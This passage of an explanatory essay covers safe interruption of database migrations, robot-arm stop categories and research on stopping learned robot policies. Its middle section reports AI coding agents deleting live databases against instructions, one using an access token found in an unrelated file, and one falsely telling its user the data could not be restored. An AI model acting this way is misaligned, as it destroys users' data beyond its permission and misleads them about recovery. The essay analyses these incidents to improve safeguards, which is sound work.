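At most two neighbouring states are in use at once. While some servers ignore the index and others only delete from it, no server can create an entry, so none can be left behind. During the next change, some servers add entries, but all of them delete entries when needed. The index still lacks entries for earlier customers, so once every server is in the write-only state, a background program adds them. The servers start searching with the index only after that program finishes.

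Rae and colleagues prove that each of these changes keeps the data consistent, and that a change is safe if and only if its reverse is. An operator who stops partway can therefore leave the index in its current state, continue, or go back. Going all the way back also requires deleting the index's entries before the servers start ignoring it again. The background program can't do its work in one atomic step, so the researchers required it to be "resumable and idempotent".

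F1 also limits how long the mixed period can last. Each server holds its schema on a lease of several minutes and has to reread the current version to renew it. A server that can't renew shuts itself down, and the data store rejects late writes based on an expired schema. Under this rule, a server like Knight's eighth would have either picked up the new version or stopped working, even if nobody had noticed it was out of date.

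A typical change that needed no background work took 10 to 20 minutes, and over ten weeks in production the median write took 67 per cent longer while a change was in progress. The formal proof led the team to two subtle bugs in the system they were already running.

### Testing the halfway state

Amazon applies similar reasoning to ordinary updates. To change the format of its saved data, for example from XML to JSON, a team first updates every server to read both formats but keep writing the old one. A second update then makes the servers write the new format. Reversing either update alone is safe, but reversing both would leave servers unable to read data saved in the new format. AWS therefore recommends checking that the first update has reached every server and then waiting, usually for a few days, before starting the second.

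Its engineers also test the halfway state. They update about half the servers in a test system, run realistic traffic through the mix of old and new versions, finish the update, and then reverse it in the same two stages. Earlier tests missed faults because the test system had only one server per service, or because engineers updated all the servers at once, so two versions never ran together. According to a DynamoDB paper quoted by Willison (2022), the state after a rollback may differ from the original one, and teams often forget to test it.

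An agent could run the same test before it updates the real system. If the half-updated test system works for a day, stopping partway through the real update is probably tolerable for at least a day.

### Three databases that agents wiped

In the best-known accidents involving agents and databases, each agent completed an action that it should never have started, rather than being interrupted partway through a sensible job.

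In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr, was building an application with an agent from the software company Replit. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), the agent deleted his live database even though he had told it not to change any code without permission. In screenshots that Analytics India Magazine describes, the agent said it had seen an empty database and assumed its command would be safe.

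The agent also told Lemkin that nobody could restore the data. He tried Replit's rollback feature anyway and it worked, according to his posts, which LatestLY reproduced. The Stack points out that Replit had already documented that a rollback covered database changes. Recovery depended on a saved checkpoint and on Lemkin testing the agent's claim. Fortune (2025) reports that Replit then began separating test databases from live ones automatically and worked on a planning mode in which the agent can't change anything.

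PocketOS, which makes booking software for car-rental firms, lost its live database on 24 April 2026. Its founder, Crane, describes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* how a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 ran into a password problem in a test environment and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. The agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send one deletion request to Railway, the company that hosted the data. It had assumed the volume belonged only to the test environment. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the volume's backups.

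Crane restored a three-month-old copy of the database, which created a new partial state because the restore did not roll back the records at Stripe, the payment company. Newer customers had no account in the restored database, but Stripe still had them on record and kept billing them.

Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that Railway recovered the lost data within days, apparently in full. According to Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site even for customers who haven't set up any backups. He adds that customers could undo a deletion made through Railway's website for 48 hours, but one made through its API, which the agent used, took effect at once. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API.

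Other Railway customers couldn't rely on getting the same result. Eleven days before PocketOS, a customer lost a volume through the same interface, and a Railway employee replied in *Postgress volume lost* that the deletion was permanent. A later customer, docrocket-mad, wiped a database with a command run inside it and asked for help in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. The answer on Railway's forum was that its safeguards cover the deletion of a whole volume, not commands that a customer's own database carries out. docrocket-mad had copied the raw files before restarting anything and was trying to rebuild the data from the write-ahead log.

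The third case, which the AI Incident Database's *Prisma* dates to 28 July 2026, happened during a migration. A developer had given a Claude Opus 5 agent access to a personal website's live database. The agent was using Prisma, a tool that can compare a database's structure with the one its migrations would produce. To make the comparison, Prisma empties a disposable "shadow" database and replays the migrations in it. The agent gave Prisma the live database's address as the address of the shadow database.

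Prisma reset all 22 tables. The Russian news site SecurityLab reports that the migrations folder was also out of date, so the reset didn't recreate two of the tables, even as empty ones. The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content from backups and other places that held parts of it.

In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, an article on Prisma's own blog, Madden (2026) blames such accidents on tools more than on agents. This is at least partly right. Prisma's *ORM 6.15.0, AI Safety Guardrails for Destructive Commands & More* describes an earlier release that made AI agents ask for confirmation before running "migrate reset". The agent in July ran "migrate diff", whose name suggests a harmless comparison. But the developer had also given the agent full access to live data, and a read-only account would have prevented the loss.

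### Wrong actions and unfinished ones

One way to tell an interrupted action from a wrong one is to ask whether finishing it would make things better. Finishing the update at Knight would have removed the fault, and a three-statement migration that stops after its first statement needs the other two. At PocketOS, nothing was left to finish, and the only way to repair the damage was to restore the earlier state.

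Safe interruption points and resumable steps help with unfinished work, but they would not have saved any of the three databases. A stop button would hardly have helped either. One user of Google's Antigravity reported in a forum post titled *Critical Bug Report* that they stopped an agent's command but found the database already empty. Protection against a wrong action comes from an account that can't delete live data, a delay before deletions take effect, and a backup that the agent can't reach.

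How much data can be recovered also depends on when the backup was made. Railway's documentation distinguishes snapshots, which restore the database as it was at fixed times, from point-in-time recovery, which can restore it to any moment covered by its saved logs. If the last snapshot was at 2 a.m. and an agent wipes the database at 5 p.m., restoring the snapshot loses 15 hours of bookings, while point-in-time recovery could lose only seconds. According to the documentation, restoring a backup also removes any newer ones, so someone who restores the wrong copy in a hurry may destroy a better one.

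Delayed deletion, the most useful of these protections, can itself cause data loss when someone interrupts a sensible job. Suppose an agent moves a firm's data to a new host and schedules the old database for deletion in 48 hours. The next morning the firm stops the agent and goes back to the old database. Stopping the agent doesn't cancel the deletion, so the following day the old host deletes the database while the firm is using it. A recovery program therefore has to look for scheduled deletions as well as calls in progress, and cancel them before it does anything else.

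## Stopping a robot arm that is holding something

A robot arm holding a load in mid-air has to keep working against gravity to hold it there, whereas a half-migrated database stays as it is until a program changes it. A moving arm also needs some distance to stop. Whoever designs the stop therefore has to decide how hard the arm brakes and whether it stays powered afterwards.

### Cutting the power or keeping it

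IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* describes them for that company's arms:

- **Category 0:** remove the power immediately.
- **Category 1:** bring the arm to rest under control, then remove the power.
- **Category 2:** bring the arm to rest under control and leave the power on.

The table assumes an arm with brakes that clamp when the power goes, and a gripper and tool that share the arm's supply.

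| | Raised arm | Gripper that needs power to hold | Hot or sharp tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category 0 | The brakes stop it hard; it sags or falls if they are worn | Lets go, perhaps while the arm is still moving | A hot tool stays hot for minutes, possibly against the workpiece; a blade may spin on |
| Category 1 | The motors slow it, then the brakes hold it | Holds until the power goes, then lets go | The motor can slow a blade before the power goes; a hot tool stays hot |
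| Category 2 | The motors hold it in place | Keeps holding | The tool stays where it is, and its heater may stay on |

Category 2 best protects the load, but according to wenglor's *Stop Category*, a machine may use only categories 0 and 1 in the event of danger. This is probably because a faulty controller could still move an arm that has power.

*Protective stop and emergency stop*, part of a manual for ABB robots, lists a category 1 stop as the default. In this type of stop, the motors bring the arm to rest, and the controller removes their power after about one second. If the gripper loses power at the same time, it drops the load even though the arm stopped smoothly.

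The brakes that then hold the arm can fail too. Schneider Electric's *Run-On Motions of the Robot for Risk Analysis* warns against treating the motor's holding brake as a safety device and notes that it withstands only a limited number of brake operations.

In a thread titled *Loosing payload* on Universal Robots' forum, a user quotes the company's instruction to build grippers so that a power cut creates no hazard, such as a falling workpiece. The user adds that a vacuum gripper drops its load within about a second of losing power. A gripper held shut by springs would keep its grip, but it would also keep holding a person's hand if it had closed on one.

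### What the current robot standard requires

The main safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which ISO (2025), the International Organization for Standardization, revised last year. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* explains that since September 2026 a manufacturer that follows it benefits from a presumption that its robot meets the corresponding requirements of EU machinery law. The standard covers three kinds of stop:

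- An **emergency stop** ends all hazardous machine functions.
- A **protective stop** ends the hazards that a safety device guards against, for example when a sensor detects a person.
- A **normal stop**, which is new, is for occasions such as the end of a shift. It should happen safely, for example without unintentionally releasing the load.

IBF Solutions adds that the normal stop should reduce misuse of the emergency stop. This may also reduce wear on the brakes. By default, the protective stop must be more reliable than the emergency stop, presumably because people depend on it every day and use the emergency stop as a backup.

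KAN's *Revision of EN ISO 10218, Safety requirements for industrial robots* describes the final drafts of the revision, which also cover power failures, particularly where gravity could move the arm dangerously. It must be possible to lock a robot in position with the power off. Part 1 of the standard also has a clause on moving the arm without drive power, which matters if the arm has pinned somebody against a table.

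ISO treats a robot as "partly completed machinery" in Part 1 and covers the finished installation, including the gripper, in Part 2. This division works well in a factory where the engineer who installs the arm knows what it will lift, but less well for an arm that picks up whatever someone asks for.

### Braking with a 2 kg load

Suppose a gripper holds a 2 kg load between two upright fingers, with a coefficient of friction of 0.5. If each finger presses with force F, friction at each finger can support up to 0.5F, so the two fingers together can support up to F. The load weighs 2 × 9.8, or about 20 newtons, so each finger has to press with at least about 20 newtons to hold it.

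If the arm is lowering the load at 1 m/s and brakes at a rate a, friction has to slow the load as well as support its weight. Each finger then needs

N = 2 × (9.8 + a).

Braking at 5 m/s² requires a grip force of about 30 N per finger. If the gripper can press with only 25 N per finger, the arm can brake at no more than 25/2 − 9.8 = 2.7 m/s². At that rate, an arm moving at 1 m/s stops in 0.37 seconds, over a distance of v²/2a, or about 0.19 m.

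Decelerating at 5 m/s² would stop the arm in only 0.10 m, but the gripper would slow faster than the load. Even if friction stayed the same, the load would slide almost 9 cm through the fingers, far enough to slip out of many grippers. Friction also tends to fall once surfaces start to slide. If the coefficient dropped below 0.39, the fingers couldn't hold the load even after the arm had stopped.

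The direction of movement makes a large difference, because gravity helps to slow a rising load.

| Movement at 1 m/s | Hardest braking with a 25 N grip | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|
| Down | 2.7 m/s² | 19 cm |
| Sideways, parallel to the finger pads | 7.8 m/s² | 6 cm |
| Up | 22 m/s² | 2 cm |

Suppose somebody reaches under the load when it is 15 cm above their hand. The gentle stop takes 19 cm, so the load hits the hand, and the hard stop may drop the load on it. Neither category 0 nor category 1 helps at this point, but a slower arm could have stopped in time. At 0.9 m/s it can stop in 15 cm without losing the load. At 0.25 m/s, the most that ISO 10218's reduced-speed function allows, it needs just over 1 cm.

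These distances also assume that braking starts at once. A delay of a tenth of a second at 1 m/s adds another 10 cm.

An interruption policy for a robot arm that is holding something has to specify a braking rate that depends on the load, the grip and the direction of travel.

### What changes when the arm runs a learned policy

In a conventional installation, an engineer enters the load's weight and programs the grip. Many newer robots instead run a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements of the arm and gripper. The output doesn't identify which contacts matter, such as a grip on a glass or a finger steadying a lid that would otherwise slide off. Software that handles stops can infer some of this by measuring the weight at the wrist and the gap between the fingers, but it would probably miss the finger on the lid.

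These models usually output a short sequence of movements, known as an action chunk, and the robot carries out several of them before the model receives a new observation. In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025), a real arm made six movements of 33 milliseconds each between observations. If a stop order took effect only at the next observation, it could be delayed by up to 0.2 seconds. At 1 m/s, the arm would travel 20 cm in that time, before beginning the 19 cm stop.

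A robot arm may keep moving after being told to stop, even if its model was trained on that instruction. *DeRail* (2026) trained a model on the instruction "remain still", using robot positions from across the workspace of ten simulated tasks. The researchers then switched the instruction to "remain still" partway through each task and discarded any movements left in the current chunk, but the arm still moved substantially.

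Removing the instruction doesn't reliably stop a robot. In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026), six trained models received an empty instruction and still completed a task in 2.5 to 94 per cent of episodes. The simplest remedy was a separate program that replaced the model's output with a command to hold still whenever there was no instruction. In a simulation based on the recorded episodes, this program prevented the robot from starting in any episode.

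People who demonstrate tasks for robots rarely stop in the middle, so recordings contain few examples of stopping. *VITA-E* (2025) adds examples by inserting a user's "Stop!" at random points in recorded movements and training the model to output a halt command. Because the points are random, this could teach a robot to stop at once even when doing so would spill or drop something.

### Checking every movement for a way to stop

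Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich doesn't rely on the policy to stop. Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, put a program between the policy and the motors. It works roughly like this:

1. The program takes the movement the policy wants and plans the next small step of it.
2. It adds a complete stopping movement to the end of that step, along the same path.
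3. It calculates all the space the arm could occupy during the step and the stop, and all the space a person could reach in the same time.
4. If the two don't overlap, the arm takes the step. If they do, the arm carries out the last stopping movement that passed the check.

As long as the arm starts from a safe standstill, it always has a way to stop that has been checked for safety. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes the check for each part of the arm and each part of the human body.

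The guarantee depends on the stopped arm being safe. *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites ISO 10218-1 and gives a completely stopped robot as an example of a state that remains safe. That is reasonable for collisions, since an arm that isn't moving is much less likely to hurt a person. But it again assumes that halting is harmless, and it doesn't account for a load that slips out during the stop.

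The method could also keep the load in the gripper if the program limited how hard the arm brakes. Römer and colleagues let each joint of their arm accelerate or brake at up to 10 radians per second squared. If a joint half a metre from the gripper brakes that hard, the gripper slows at 5 m/s², the rate that shakes the 2 kg load loose. A limit of about 5.4 radians per second squared would prevent this. The stopping movement would then be longer, so the arm would have to slow down or stop while people were further away.

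### Stopping on the planned path and starting again

A policy may also perform badly when it resumes. Its training examples show an arm moving through the middle of a task, but a safety program may leave the arm somewhere that no example covers. This is more likely with safety programs that push the arm aside to avoid a person.

Römer and colleagues therefore slow or stop the arm on the path it had already planned. They worked mainly with diffusion policies, which learn from demonstrations and generate each action chunk by gradually turning random noise into movements. Their program, PACS, turns the whole chunk into a smooth path and applies a check like Althoff's up to 1,000 times a second. They also left the arm's speed out of the policy's input, so that a stationary arm doesn't give it unusual input.

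PACS was tested on sorting blocks while a person took some of them, taking blocks from a moving hand, and putting a forkful of food into a mouth. Most of the feeding tests used a printed face. Without PACS, the policies completed 79 per cent of runs but broke the safety limits 56 per cent of the time. With it, they completed 80 per cent and had no violations. On the sorting task, a rival program that steers the arm away from people completed 43 per cent of runs, compared with 80 per cent for PACS.

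With 30 runs per condition, the difference between 79 and 80 per cent means little, but the gap between 43 and 80 per cent is large. The results support braking on the path over swerving, at least when the obstacle is a person who will soon move. An arm that only brakes can't get past an obstacle that doesn't move. PACS also requires measurements of people's positions to within a known error.

Even an arm that can resume its task correctly may do so at the wrong moment. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, guidance from the US workplace safety regulator, describes a worker who cleaned the surface of a sensor while a robot was in automatic mode. The clean sensor then signalled that the robot could continue, and the robot hit the worker. An arm stopped by a person should stay stopped until a person restarts it.

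### Predicting a failure and backing away

The best time to stop is before the load starts to slip. Several groups have built detectors that estimate whether a learned policy is about to fail. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) points out that examples of failure are expensive and sometimes dangerous to collect. Its method works without them, by slightly altering a model's parameters and measuring how much the resulting actions differ. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) also needs no examples of failure. It checks whether the model's internal activity differs from that seen in training, and whether successive action chunks are inconsistent with each other.

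Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) use 3,180 labelled episodes in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*. Their detector reads the model's internal layers and comes with upper limits on how often it misses a failure or raises a false alarm. On unfamiliar tasks, those limits held in 86 per cent of runs at best, compared with at most 21 per cent for other methods. The detector also predicts the kind of failure, which is useful because a slipping grip and a jammed arm need different responses.

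Stopping at every alarm is rarely a good response because it leaves the task undone. In *SafeLoop*, Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that halting at every predicted hazard left almost no tasks completed. They instead use physical checkpoints. About once a second, a small program lets the arm continue, records its current pose as safe, or moves it back to a recorded pose. After the arm moves back, the policy tries again and may produce a different movement.

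In simulated tests of a model called π0, an object fell, toppled or got knocked in 30.2 per cent of runs without *SafeLoop* and 6.8 per cent with it. Stopping the arm when an older detector gave a warning reduced the share only to 10.7 per cent, because the warnings often came after the object had dropped. Task success stayed at about 59 per cent. On two real arms folding cloth, stacking cups and putting away a toy, hazards fell by about 78 per cent.

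Backing away restores only the arm's pose. Each recorded pose contains the joint angles and the predicted risk, but not the positions of objects, and Lou and colleagues state that *SafeLoop* cannot undo irreversible changes to the scene. If the arm has knocked over a cup, returning to an earlier pose leaves the cup on its side.

### Teaching a policy to keep hold

*Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested what a policy does when it has to abandon a task in the middle. The researchers first trained policies not to perform certain tasks, such as placing a wine bottle on a rack. In simulation, a policy without this training then began the forbidden task, and the trained policy took over partway.

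Several trained policies never turned on a stove when they began from the starting position, but did so in every run when they took over midway. Others dropped the bottle, which left the task unfinished. The table gives average results after a takeover for some of the methods.

| Method | Finished the forbidden task | Physical incident, such as a drop |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 99.7% | 12.1% |
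| RMU, which disrupts the model's internal picture of the task | 50.6% | 14.4% |
| GradDiff, which trains the model away from the demonstrated movements | 11.7% | 27.5% |
| Refusal FT, which trains the arm to return to its home position | 11.6% | 4.1% |
| SAFI, which trains the arm to hold still | 1.3% | 0% |

GradDiff prevented most of the forbidden tasks but more than doubled the rate of physical incidents. Counting only unfinished tasks would have made it look successful.

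SAFI, the method Liu and colleagues propose, changes the training examples for the forbidden task. It replaces the arm's movement with a command to stay put and repeats the current gripper command, so a closed gripper stays closed. The policy is trained on these changed examples alongside the original examples of permitted tasks. It still completed 96.9 and 93.1 per cent of the permitted tasks in two task sets, but completed none when the original examples were left out of training.

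The results cover only tasks in which holding still was a good response. Before training, Liu and colleagues ran an ordinary script that held the arm still, and they used SAFI only where the script prevented the task and caused no incident. An operator could therefore stop the arm on those tasks with the same script, without any training. SAFI's advantage is that the policy detects a forbidden task and holds still without an order.

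Holding still is also temporary, since batteries run down and vacuum seals leak. Neither SAFI nor *SafeLoop* sets the load down, so an engineer would have to add that. A fuller stop for the 2 kg load might be:

1. Brake along the planned path at no more than 2.7 m/s².
2. Hold the load with the power on, while a separate program checks that the arm isn't moving.
3. If sensors confirm a clear surface below, lower the load at 0.25 m/s or less and release it. From a height of 1 m this takes at least four seconds.
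4. Remove the power.

If the check in step 3 fails, the arm should keep holding and call a person. An operator also needs an emergency stop that skips the sequence, because the arm itself may be hurting somebody.

### Robots that fall when the power goes

Cutting the power to an arm bolted to the floor at least won't topple it, but a two-legged robot will usually fall, because it has to keep adjusting its joints to balance. If a 1.7 m robot fell like a stiff pole, its head would hit the floor at about 7 m/s. A real robot would probably crumple instead, but it and whatever it was carrying could still land on somebody.

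Freezing the joints is no better if the robot has one foot in the air. It has to finish the step, or take another, before it can stand still. It then has to keep balancing while it stands, and can safely lose power only after it has sat or knelt down. Its balance control therefore has to be fail-operational, like an airliner's flight controls, even if the rest of the robot can stop.

In a demonstration in *HODAgent* (2026), a user told a humanoid robot to stop while it was walking to an entrance. The system cancelled the walk, confirmed that the robot had stopped, and kept the entrance on its list as an unfinished task until the user asked it to continue. A simpler agent didn't turn the user's words into a cancellation of the walk already in progress, so the robot reached the entrance while it was supposed to be waiting.

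Existing safety standards don't fully cover these robots. According to a proposal to ISO for a new standard, ISO 10218 doesn't cover the risks of a robot that moves around, and the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that have to balance. The new standard, ISO 25785-1, will cover robots that "could become unstable in the absence of power". In June 2026, ISO listed it as a committee draft, an early stage at which national experts comment. *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, by Novanta, a company that takes part in the work, puts the start of development in July 2025 and describes a three-year timeline, which would mean publication around mid-2028.

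The draft covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. It also leaves out hazardous loads such as molten metal and acid, which are among the most dangerous things a robot could be carrying when it falls. A separate standard, ISO 13482, covers robots in homes and shops, and its revision was in the final approval stage in June.

### Pouring and cutting

For some tasks, holding the object perfectly still is the wrong response to a stop order. Suppose a robot is pouring water from a full one-litre jug into a 250 ml glass at 50 ml a second, and an operator stops it when the glass is half full. If the arm freezes with the jug tilted, the water keeps flowing and the glass overflows two and a half seconds later. To stop the pouring, the arm has to tilt the jug back after the stop order. An arm holding a hot glue gun against plastic also has to move the gun away.

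No movement of the arm can put poured water back in the jug, and running a saw backwards through its cut doesn't rejoin the metal. Gray, writing about databases, called actions like these "real actions". At best, a person can find another use for the cut part or replace it.

Returning the arm to an earlier pose can add to the damage. If the robot goes back and restarts the pour, it may add another 250 ml to a glass that already holds 125 ml. A payment system can be built to reject a duplicate charge, but a glass has no such safeguard, so the robot has to look at the glass or weigh it before pouring again. Similarly, a sawing robot has to measure the part before making another cut.
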